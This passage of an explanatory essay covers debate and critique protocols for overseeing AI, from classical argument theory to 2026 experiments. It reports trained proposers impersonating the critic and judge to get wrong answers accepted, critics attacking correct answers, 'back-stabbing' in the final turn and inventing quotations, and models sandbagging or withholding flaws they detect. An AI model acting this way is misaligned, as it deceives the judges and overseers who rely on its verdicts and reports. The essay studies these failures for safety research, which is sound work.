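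All these permissions can also help someone who just wants to avoid losing. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle says the aim against contentious opponents is to avoid seeming refuted. If the opponent asks for a premise that follows from the thesis but is false, the answerer should accuse him of begging the question, that is, of assuming what he has to prove. On subjects where opinion is divided, the answerer can change the terminology without anyone noticing, which will make his position irrefutable. In the *Topics*, though, Aristotle ranks objections that merely use up the time as the worst kind.

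### Breaking off, or not starting

Sometimes the questioner should stop. Aristotle calls anyone who keeps asking one thing at length a bad inquirer. If the answerer has been answering, the questioner is either babbling or repeating himself, since an argument needs only a few premises. If the answerer has not, the questioner is at fault for not rebuking him or ending the discussion.

It may be better not to start some arguments. In the last chapter of the *Topics*, Aristotle advises against arguing with just anyone, because "there are some people with whom any argument is bound to degenerate". He says it is fair, but not good form, to try anything against someone who will try anything to avoid seeming beaten. He adds that even people who are only practising together cannot avoid contentious argument.

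Declining to argue at the start leaves no claim undefended, because nobody has made one yet. But models in a debate protocol do not choose their opponents, so this advice is for the people who pair them.

### Concede, deny or doubt

Medieval logicians turned Aristotle's format into a stricter game called *obligationes* ("obligations"), which became widespread in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, its purpose was strictly logical, not to find out facts. In the best-known version, an *opponent* posits a statement, typically false, and a *respondent* decides whether to admit it. If he does, he must answer every further statement with "I concede it", "I deny it" or "I doubt it".

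Under the standard rules, which come from Walter Burley, the respondent must

- concede a statement that follows from the posited one together with what he has already conceded and denied
- deny a statement that these rule out
- answer any other statement from his own knowledge, and say "I doubt it" if he does not know.

Suppose the opponent posits that either the shop is open or it is raining. The respondent can see that it isn't raining, but doesn't know whether the shop is open.

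| Opponent | Respondent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is open. | I doubt it. | The posited statement does not settle this, and the respondent does not know. |
| It is raining. | I deny it. | The posited statement does not settle this either, but the respondent knows it is false. |
| The shop is open. | I concede it. | One of the two statements must hold, and the respondent has denied the other. |

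(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same example with letters in place of the sentences.)

"I doubt it" is correct at the first step and a mistake at the third. The respondent may say it only when neither logic nor his own knowledge settles the matter, so it is a real answer and not an evasion. At the third step, the opponent can prove the doubt wrong because the statement follows from what the respondent has already accepted. A false doubt at the first step is much harder to expose, because whether it is false depends on what the respondent privately knows. When an AI model falsely says it does not know, this is hard to expose for the same reason.

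Roger Swyneshed proposed different rules in the 1330s. Under these rules, the respondent compares each statement only with the posited one, so he would say "I doubt it" at the third step as well. This is easier because he doesn't have to remember his earlier replies, but he may concede several statements that cannot all be true.

Under Burley's rules, an opponent can also make a respondent who has to answer everything concede any statement that is consistent with a false starting point. Suppose the opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, then says, "Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania, or the Moon is inhabited." The first half is in fact true, so the respondent must concede the whole statement. The opponent then says, "The Moon is inhabited." This follows from the posited statement and the concession, so the respondent must concede it too. This does no harm in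 the game, because nobody treats the replies as testimony, but a judge who reads a debater's forced concessions as sincere could be badly misled.

In *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance*, Dutilh Novaes (2005) explains that the respondent in these games loses if he concedes contradictory statements, and the opponent loses if the respondent stays consistent for the agreed time. The opponent ends the game by saying *cedat tempus* ("time is up"), so the respondent can't escape a bad position by leaving.

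### Who has to defend a claim, and when?

Nobody in *obligationes* has to believe the posited statement. When people argue for their own views, a refusal to answer also affects whether they may go on asserting them. *Pragma-dialectics*, a theory of argument by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, has ten rules for a *critical discussion*, in which people try to resolve a difference of opinion reasonably. Three of them bear directly on silence:

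- The *freedom rule* forbids the parties to prevent each other from putting forward standpoints or doubts.
- The *burden of proof rule* requires anyone who puts forward a standpoint to defend it if asked.
- The *closure rule* requires people to retract a standpoint they have failed to defend. If the defence was conclusive, the other party must retract its doubt.

*I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) treats a plain refusal to defend one's own standpoint as a clear violation of the burden of proof rule. This burden falls only on someone who has taken a standpoint. A critic that declares an answer wrong must therefore defend that claim, while one that asks "Why does this step follow?" is only expressing doubt and has nothing to defend. Under the closure rule, either critic must concede after a conclusive reply rather than fall silent.

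If both people have made claims, each may want the other to defend theirs first. *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) sets out the moves they can make. Suppose Ruth challenges Tom to defend his view. Tom may refuse, but Ruth can ask why, and he may then challenge her to defend hers. Ruth may also refuse, and Tom can ask her why. She may not respond by challenging him again, because she made the first challenge. She can propose that they discuss who should begin, so that they don't keep challenging each other forever.

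Van Eemeren and Houtlosser separate the duty to defend a claim from the duty to defend it now, which they call the *burden of initiative*. Listeners may normally presume that what a speaker says is acceptable, so a person who objects has to give a reason first. The speaker has to go first if the remark conflicts with premises the two people already share. If I tell you that Jan's train leaves at ten and you think it leaves at twenty past nine, you should give your reason before I have to give mine. But if I accuse you of dropping my vase, I can't demand that you prove you didn't, because an accusation conflicts with how you understood things between us. The burden shifts once the person who has it gives adequate support, so after you justify your doubt about the train, I have to defend what I told you.

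These are rules for ordinary conversation, where people have some reason to trust each other. By that standard the critic in the counting problem would have to go first, since 70 is a piece of information rather than an accusation. But a critique protocol has a judge because nobody should presume that the proposer is right. If the proposer never has to defend its answer until the critic has proved an error, wrong answers will survive whenever the critic is weak. But a critic that can demand a proof of every step can keep asking forever, like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser note that criminal trials and parliaments settle the order of defence by fixed procedure, and a protocol can do the same.

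### Why repetition needs a limit

Someone can obey all these rules and still delay by repeating permitted moves. *Dialogical logic*, which Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed from the 1950s, has rules that explicitly prevent this. A *Proponent* states a thesis and an *Opponent* challenges it. Each later move either challenges an earlier statement or answers a challenge, and a player with no permitted move left loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* explains that the rules ensure one player wins after a finite number of moves.

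A small example shows how a losing player could otherwise go on for ever. In the formal version of the game, the Proponent may assert a simple statement only if the Opponent has already asserted it.

1. The Proponent claims, "If it is cold and dark, then it is snowing."
2. The Opponent grants that it is cold and dark, and demands that the Proponent show it is snowing.
3. The Proponent cannot say so, because the Opponent has not. It asks the Opponent to state the first half of what it granted, and the Opponent says, "It is cold."
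4. The Proponent asks for the second half, and the Opponent says, "It is dark."

Neither reply helps the Proponent, but without a limit it can keep asking for the first half and then the second, and so never lose. If it may challenge the same statement only twice, it has no move left after the fourth step and loses. Logicians call such limits *repetition ranks*.

A limit can also be too strict. Suppose the Proponent claims, "It is snowing or it is not snowing", and the Opponent asks which. The Proponent can't yet assert that it is snowing, so it says that it is not. The Opponent challenges this by asserting that it is snowing. Now the Proponent can return to the original question and answer "It is snowing", because the Opponent has just said so, and it wins. The rules for classical logic allow this second answer. If they allowed only one, the Proponent would lose while defending a logical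 truth. (The rules for intuitionistic logic, which does not accept this law, do not allow it.)

In a formal game, anyone can see when a challenge is repeated, but an AI debater can ask for the same definition in ten different wordings, so the judge has to recognise the repetition. A turn limit is easier to enforce, though it also cuts off debaters who are making progress.

### A test for legitimate refusal

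None of these theories gives a single test for refusals, but it is possible to build one from their rules. On this synthesis, a refusal to answer is legitimate if it meets four conditions:

1. It is open. The participant says that it is not answering, as Aristotle's answerer does with "I do not understand", and does not quietly change the terminology.
2. It gives a reason, such as an ambiguity or a counterexample.
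3. It points to something that can be repaired. Once the questioner has chosen a sense or narrowed the claim, the participant has to answer.
4. It does not shield a claim that the participant still maintains. Someone who will not defend a claim has to withdraw it.

"I don't know" can pass this test, since the speaker may be able to say what information would help. But if the speaker's own claim depends on the missing answer, they must weaken or withdraw it. A questioner who stops because the other person keeps dodging can also pass by naming the unanswered question. The test does not apply to people who decline to start an argument, because they have made no claim and agreed to no rules.

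It is harder to apply when the reason for refusing lies outside the argument. Suppose a critic tells the judge that a laboratory's safety plan is inadequate because an intruder could bypass the air filters. The judge asks how, and the critic refuses to say because the instructions would help a saboteur. The refusal is open and the reason is serious. A repair is also possible, since the critic could explain the method privately to a security inspector. But the critic still maintains that the plan is inadequate, so it fails the fourth condition.

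The critic may still be right to keep the method secret, but it can't ask the judge to treat the claim as defended. It could withdraw the claim, or it could say only that it has a concern it can't explain here and ask for the inspector.

Under this rule, the judge may approve a dangerous plan if the critic was right and no inspector is available. Letting the critic win by saying the details are too dangerous to share seems worse to me as a general rule, because it could say the same about a safe plan and the judge could not tell the difference. When a wrong approval would do much more harm than a delay, the judge can postpone the decision until someone has heard the details, without accepting that the critic is right.

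## Why do models refuse, concede or hold back?

A transcript may show that a refusal was illegitimate, but it rarely shows what caused it, and different causes need different remedies. When a model in a debate or critique protocol gives up, or says nothing about a flaw, there are four main possibilities:

- *Training for honesty or harmlessness.* Developers train models not to state falsehoods or help people do harm. A model may stick to this when someone assigns it a wrong answer to defend.
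- *Inability.* The model cannot find the argument it needs, or cannot put it into words.
- *A protocol that makes silence pay.* Suppose a critic gains one point for an objection the judge accepts, loses three for one the judge rejects, and gets nothing for silence. Objecting then pays only if the chance of acceptance is above 75%. A critic with a sound objection and a 60% chance of convincing the judge does best to keep quiet.
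- *Deliberate underperformance.* The model could make the argument and would earn a reward for it, but holds back to influence how people train or use it.

Experimenters can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if the model now argues fully |
|---|---|
| Use a version of the model without honesty and harmlessness training | That training |
| Allow more time, or show examples of good objections | Inability |
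| Remove the penalty for rejected objections | The protocol |

If a model stops conceding when it is given the correct answer to defend, this does not show whether it had conceded out of honesty or inability, because correct answers are usually also easier to defend.

The table has no row for deliberate underperformance because a model that holds back on purpose could keep doing so after each of these changes, and it would then look like a model that lacks the ability. Better evidence would be that the same model does well on equally hard tasks where it has no reason to hold back, or that its internal activity shows it had detected the flaw. Even if the model had detected the flaw, it could have not reported it for some reason other than holding back on purpose.

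### Conceding the wrong side

In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran in late 2023 and early 2024, debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, even when the prompt explicitly told them not to, and did so much more than debaters with the right answer. The researchers attributed this to training on human ratings, which they thought encourages honesty, and expected models without harmlessness training to argue better. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument.

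Whether debaters gave up also depended on the questions. Khan and colleagues used questions about long stories, partly because a debater can usually find quotations that make a wrong answer look right. They paired each correct answer with the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting. On datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, a persuasive case for the wrong answer is much harder to build. Debaters on those datasets often gave up or pointed out the errors in their own solutions, and better prompts did not fix this. So both honesty and inability probably contribute, because a debater with no good argument has to offer a bad one or admit defeat, and its training favours admitting defeat.

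Concessions by the wrong side raise the judge's accuracy, because they give away the answer. Suppose that 20% of debates end in such a concession, and that the judge is right in 70% of the rest. The measured accuracy is

0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 70% = 76%.

A second protocol with no concessions and 74% accuracy would look worse than the first, although its judge did better when both sides argued. Khan and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave the wrong side its own prompt with tips on deception. Accuracy improved, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They point out that if the wrong side always gave up, accuracy would be 100%, but the protocol would be useless for questions where the model doesn't know the answer. They therefore chose prompts by how often a debater won across debates on both the right and wrong sides, since a debater that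 gives up loses.

Researchers should report the concession rate and the 70% accuracy on debates without a concession alongside the 76% overall. The 70% likely understates what the judge would have scored if nobody had conceded, because models tend to concede when the wrong answer is hardest to defend. If the judge would have got 90% of the conceded debates right anyway, overall accuracy without concessions would have been 74%, and the concessions would have added only two points.

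The 76% figure is a fair measure if the models keep conceding in use. But training can teach a critic to stop conceding, so a figure measured before training may not hold afterward.

### Why concession rates vary

Newer models may concede much less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned a language model one of two answers to a question and told it to persuade a person. This resembles a consultancy, since nobody argued for the other answer. In the fourth experiment, some people talked to a language model and others to a human persuader. The language model conceded in 0 of 702 conversations, and the human persuaders conceded in 39 of 614 (6.4%).

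The zero partly reflects the choice of questions. Before the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the questions with the most concessions (they report removing six in their description of the method, but name only two in their analysis). Across all four experiments, language models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. Eleven of the thirty questions produced no concessions, while a single question produced 48% of them. It asks when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time.

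On the questions the researchers kept, the language model in the earlier experiments had still conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a false answer. The design of the fourth experiment implies roughly 225 such conversations, so the earlier rate would have produced about ten concessions. The researchers had also replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which they think may follow instructions more strictly. GPT-5 does not seem more honest. On matched questions, it made false statements in 96% of the conversations where it defended a false answer, compared with 97% for GPT-4.5. It also made misleading statements more often, though raters agreed poorly on what counted as misleading.

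The zero also covers only explicit reversals. A separate check looked for persuaders who never argued for their assigned answer and found them in 3.5% of all conversations with language model persuaders and 9.1% of those with human persuaders. The count of concessions had missed about two thirds of these cases.

The results fit a mixture of causes, in which a model argues for a false answer until it becomes too hard to do so coherently. Models conceded more often on some false answers than on others, which honesty training alone would not explain. They were not only giving in to pressure either, because in 14 of 119 concessions they corrected people who already agreed with the false answer. The concession rate also rose from 0.8% in a person's first conversation to 9.0% in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that models may follow instructions less well as the text they process grows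 longer.

Even a few concessions can affect a result. In 677 conversations comparing true and false answers, the odds of success were about 1.7 times higher for true answers. Without the 12 concessions, the figure fell to about 1.5 and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers warn that leaving these cases out could also bias the result, because a model may concede to the people it would have failed to persuade anyway.

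### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

To tell whether a critic is leaving out a flaw it knows about, researchers have to compare what it writes with what it can detect. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to answer questions, identify whether an answer contained a flaw, and write critiques. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and a good critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

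The researchers measured these abilities on a common scale so that they could subtract one from another. The gap between detecting and stating flaws is how much better a model is at telling good answers from poor ones than at showing a person what is wrong. A model with a large gap might correctly say that the summary is flawed, then write a critique that doesn't mention the video game. The same model learned all the tasks, so whatever it knew when judging an answer should also have been available when it wrote a critique.

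Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but saw no clear sign that the models' ability to critique was catching up with their ability to detect flaws. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate".

In this case, the models seem more likely to have been unable to point out the flaws than unwilling to. A model may recognise a poor summary from a general impression without being able to find the specific mistake. Training also gave these models no reason to hide flaws, because they learned by imitating critiques written by people and were not rewarded for keeping quiet. The critique task also made them write something even when an answer was perfect. Their critiques were still useful. People who saw them found 45% of the flaws that other people had deliberately planted, compared with 27% for people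 who did not see them.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) provides more recent evidence from different tasks. Researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning that models write out before answering, and the models sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning that they had found or corrected a mistake. The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity linked to this silent correction, and adjusting it changed how well the models detected errors. Similar evidence from a critic's internal activity could help show whether it missed a flaw or found it and said nothing. But a model solving a problem for itself has less reason to mention an error than a critic whose job is to report it.

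*DistressBench* (2026) tests how models support people in crisis. When a reply left out something it should have contained, the researchers checked whether the model could tell a text that met the requirement from one that did not. Models failed this check in only 4.1% of cases across 22 models, so few of the omissions happened because a model couldn't recognise what was missing. But recognising the missing element did not ensure that a model would supply it. When the researchers gave models their own account of what was missing, the new reply met the requirement only 53.2% of the time.

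The models also defended the omission as correct in 39.4% of their explanations for leaving out practical resources, but in only 5.3% of those for leaving out compassion. These explanations are weak evidence of why a model left something out, because it may produce them after the fact. But they raise the possibility that training sometimes teaches models that saying less is right.

Neither study repeats the 2022 comparison with a critic that addresses a judge. Researchers could do this by rewarding a current critic first for classifying a set of solutions correctly and then for persuading a judge, and comparing the flaws it finds with the flaws it reports. Kenton and colleagues' classification experiment covers the first step.

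### May a model decline on principle?

Arguing for an assigned answer is not necessarily dishonest, so honesty does not always require a model to concede when it thinks that answer is false. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to *sincere* assertions, in which a speaker claims that something is true. Arguing a side at someone's request is a *performative* assertion, because both parties know that the words may not express the speaker's own view. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, says they should generally agree to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, but this rule gives less guidance about factual claims that a model has good reason to think false.

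If performative assertions are not lies, a debater can honestly defend 70 in the counting problem as long as the judge knows that the answer was assigned. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment did not meet this condition. People heard only that they were talking to "an advisor", and would naturally have taken the advice as sincere. A model would have had a better reason to refuse there than in an openly announced debate.

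The permission should also cover only arguing for the assigned side, not inventing evidence. A judge who knows that the sides are assigned can discount a debater's confidence, but still relies on its quotations and calculations. If the debater for 70 can only make its case by claiming that 10 is not a multiple of 5, it has no honest argument and should concede.

In some debates, even an honest argument could do harm. For example, patients might read a persuasive case for a dangerous medical treatment. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline as a conscientious objector, without always giving its reasons. But Claude must be open about declining, and must not deliver a weaker result while pretending to have done its best.

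If a model openly refuses to argue, the judge can treat the debate as having no result, but if it secretly holds back, the judge takes its weak argument as evidence for the other side.

Open refusals can still distort a protocol if a model refuses only when its assigned answer seems false. The judge can then infer which answer the model believes, and ends up trusting a model whose reliability the debate was supposed to test. Asking for objections before assigning sides would avoid this, because a model could withdraw from a topic without revealing its opinion. Letting models choose their side would also remove the conflict between a model's belief and its assigned answer, though it would change the protocol in other ways.

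### What withholding would do to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest, and continues the training while the agent is in use. The argument that the agent is safe has four steps:

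1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. In this setting, so few mistakes cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Withholding undermines the first step because training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. A debater that never uses a certain good counterargument never earns the reward for it. *Exploration hacking* means avoiding a rewarding strategy so that training will not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the models are not missing substantial rewards by leaving strategies untried.

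Without such guarantees, training can appear complete when it is not, because rewards stop rising both when the debaters have learned to play as well as possible and when they never try their best objections. Suppose the second step limits mistakes to 1% of answers, but only for agents that play nearly as well as possible. If the critic never reports one kind of error that affects 5% of answers, the agent isn't playing that well, so the limit doesn't apply. The proposer loses nothing by making the error, and its true error rate can stay at 5%. More training doesn't help, because it relies on the same kind of debate.

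An opponent would normally gain by exposing the error. In this sketch, however, one agent plays both sides during training, according to a post about the sketch by UK AISI, the government institute where Buhl and colleagues work. Whatever leads the agent to withhold an objection on one side may therefore lead it to do the same on the other.

In the sketch, a "checker" version of the model also debates each of the agent's finished research papers several times, and the company uses a paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing a false claim, all five debates in a set of five would miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if the checker withholds the objection on purpose, five debates can miss the claim as easily as one, so the checker needs exploration guarantees too.

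The sketch does not require knowing why a model withholds. Buhl and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a missed reward is easier to define than *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. It also means that innocent withholding can weaken the sketch's argument. UK AISI notes that it may be hard to train a model to turn knowledge it has picked up as rules of thumb into explicit arguments, which could partly explain the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured. Conceding out of honesty causes a different problem, because an opponent that never faces false arguments gets no practice in refuting them.

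Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to obtain exploration guarantees. Their ideas include estimating how much more reward a model could earn by exploring further, and keeping one debater fixed while continuing to train its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that it was not holding back. But its reward would also hardly fall if the opponent were withholding its strongest objections.

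UK AISI says a major gap in the sketch is the lack of robust guarantees that a model will explore fully. It adds that these guarantees are much more useful when the reward is sound. If the judge rewards misleading arguments, a model that explores fully will find more of them.

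## How do trained debaters and critics mislead the judge?

*Judge hacking* is a form of gaming in which a model learns during training to exploit the judge's recurring mistakes. In 2026, two groups of researchers each trained a proposer and a critic against each other on mathematics problems. Both groups had answer keys, so they could see when the judge was wrong. In one experiment, the critic learned to make the judge reject correct answers. In the other, at Google DeepMind, the judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one.

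### Condemning every answer

The experiment with the misleading critic appeared in a progress report on the forum LessWrong, which Kenton and colleagues cite as Wells et al. (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, to play both proposer and critic. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were the harder ones in MATH, a collection of competition questions.

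The researchers compared four ways to train the proposer:

- a consultancy, in which the judge read only the proposal
- a short debate, with a proposal and a critique
- a long debate, with a proposal, a critique, a rebuttal and a final response from the critic
- training on the answer key, with no judge

The proposer became more accurate under all four setups. As the researchers had predicted, its accuracy under both kinds of debate was between its accuracy under consultancy and under the answer key, so debate seemed to work on the measure they cared about most.

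Meanwhile, the judge's share of correct verdicts in the long debates fell sharply after about fifty training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, its verdicts were nearly perfect at the start, but it too began to reject more correct proposals, though more slowly and less often.

The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every proposal harshly, whatever its answer. It would say that a solution was incomplete and did not meet the standard of a proof. The researchers call this the *spurious-critique* strategy.

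In the long debates, the critic also learned a *back-stab* strategy. It first agreed that the proposal appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then declared it "INCORRECT" in the final turn. This strategy combines withholding and gaming, because the critic holds back its objection until the order of turns prevents the proposer from replying.

The researchers blame back-stabs on two features of the protocol, both of which are necessary. The critic always gains when the judge rejects a proposal and gets no reward for honesty, so it attacks correct answers. It also speaks last, so its attacks go unanswered.

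Proposals kept improving even though the judge rejected so many good ones, probably because training depends on comparisons. The researchers ran eight debates on each question and compared each proposer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct proposals and 30% of wrong ones, and later accepts 40% and 5%. It now rejects most correct proposals but still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so training still favours correct proposals. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected both equally often, the proposer would learn nothing from the verdicts.

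The evidence for better proposals is weak, because the main results come from one run of each protocol and the researchers worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The judge hacking is easier to believe, because it appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic did it.

### Measuring judge hacking

A judge's share of correct verdicts can look good even when the judge is nearly useless. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the answer key using four counts:

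- TP, correct solutions that the judge accepts
- TN, wrong solutions that the judge rejects
- FP, wrong solutions that the judge accepts
- FN, correct solutions that the judge rejects

The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The table uses invented numbers for 100 solutions, 75 of them correct.

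| Situation | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Proposer's win rate | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 80% | 85% | 0.58 |
| Proposer hacks the judge | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 96% | 77% | 0.24 |
| Critic hacks the judge | 30 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 31% | 54% | 0.34 |

When the proposer hacks the judge, the share of correct verdicts falls by only eight points, but the MCC falls by more than half. The MCC also falls when the critic hacks the judge, although the proposer then wins less often. The proposer's reward rises in the first case and falls in the second, so someone who watched only that reward could mistake either change for a change in the quality of the solutions.

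Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the MCC during training. This definition is imperfect because the MCC can also fall when the proposer stops making obvious mistakes and its remaining wrong answers are harder to spot. A drop in the proposer's accuracy while its reward rises is much stronger evidence of hacking.

### What a critic changed in the DeepMind experiment

When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy held near its peak.

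The proposer and critic were a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the fixed judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below this and soon exceeded it.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

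The critic raised peak accuracy by about two points, which is 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The comparison pools four runs with a critic and three without, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that training with a critic gives the higher peak, but warn that this figure is too high because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

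They consider the lack of a later decline more important than the two points. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so developers might easily train for too long.

The critic may have only delayed the hacking, which might have appeared with more training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the runs with a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. They also paired proposers and critics from slightly different points in training to see whether the later versions won more. The critic seemed to stop improving after roughly a quarter of training and the proposer after about 40%, which suggests that both had plateaued and is some evidence against a delay. A baseline with the same slow learning rate would test for a delay more directly.

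### What the proposers learned

One published transcript shows a proposer hacking the judge when there was no critic. In the problem, a secretary has nine letters to type. The boss puts them on a pile one at a time, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 has already been typed. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch.

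The proposer counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, because each of the letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not. It assumed that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can therefore take any of *k* + 1 positions in the typing order or be missing from it. Adding *k* + 2 over all 128 cases gives 704.

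Alongside the mathematics, the proposer's written solution included remarks in the name of "Bob", the prompts' name for the critic, although nobody was playing Bob. It said "Bob can't find flaws" and included approving comments in the name of the judge. The real judge then went through the argument, repeated the mistake and accepted 128.

About 90% of the proposer's solutions included this kind of impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, relied heavily on shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

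Proposers trained with a critic did not impersonate one late in training, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents, or why. Debate may prevent the impersonation because an imaginary critic who finds no flaws is less convincing when a real critic then names one.

A side experiment suggests why such tricks spread so quickly. When the researchers trained the proposers on only a fifth of the problems, the proposers learned to persuade the judge on new problems more easily than they learned to solve them. A weakness in the judge can probably be exploited on every problem, not just the few that a given mathematical technique may help with.

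### What the critics learned

Early in training, the DeepMind critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By late training it rarely did, even under the "honest broker" prompt, because it lost reward whenever the judge believed such a concession.

The critic instead developed two main strategies. It pointed out steps the proposer really had skipped or claims it had not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. They were still worth making because the critic loses nothing when a bad objection fails.

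Two transcripts show that the critic's tone did not indicate whether its criticism was correct. In one, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression. It worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic correctly objected that, at that limit, the proposer's equation would have only one real solution instead of the three it needed. The judge confirmed this after a long check.

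In the other transcript, the proposer solved a logarithm problem correctly, giving the answers 64 and 1/4. The critic falsely claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself in its treatment of a special case, and the judge rejected the objection. The critic introduced the objections in both transcripts with the same phrase from its instructions, "single, outcome-changing error", so the judge could tell them apart only by doing the algebra.

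Kenton and colleagues then made the judge much less able to do the algebra by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes. The weakened judge's MCC fell faster than the normal judge's, though having a critic was still better than having none.

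An invented quotation is easier to disprove than a quibble about wording, because anyone can check it against the proposal. It still worked on this judge, which often didn't check. Better judges may therefore change which tricks a critic learns, as well as how many.

The researchers also tested whether training could overcome instructions to mislead. They told a proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a convincing wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily. For example, it reminded itself in front of the judge that it was supposed to be wrong. It then learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions. Without a critic, this learning took about a fifth of training.

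The researchers also told a critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict, and it kept making up arithmetic errors and other flaws throughout training. The proposer, which had similar instructions, stopped lying because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic had no such alternative when the solution was correct, because honesty would have lost it the votes. Surprisingly, the proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against a critic with normal instructions.

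Even a critic with a reason to be honest may struggle to guide the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict. The task is also hard because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. Even after the critic exposes the faulty step, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find the correct answer.

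### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments disagree less than their main results suggest. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the judge does better with a critic than without one, while the Qwen researchers mainly report how the judge changed during debates. A judge could get worse during debates and still do better than it would have alone. Also, before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, their critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. They think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players.

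The experiments still differed in that the DeepMind problems were harder, so the proposer and the critic both had more to learn. Kenton and colleagues point out that, even before training, Qwen3-30B could solve most of the MATH problems and judge the solutions well. They think this is why the researchers artificially weakened it by limiting each response to 768 tokens (word fragments).

The difficulty of the problems also affects how much a critic can gain by being honest. If 95 of 100 proposals are correct, a critic that attacks only wrong answers can win at most 5 debates. To win more, it has to convince the judge that correct answers are wrong. If only 70 are correct, an honest critic can win up to 30 debates, so it has much more to gain from learning to find wrong answers. As the proposer improves, though, the honest critic has fewer wrong answers to attack, so a protocol that starts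 well could drift towards spurious critiques.

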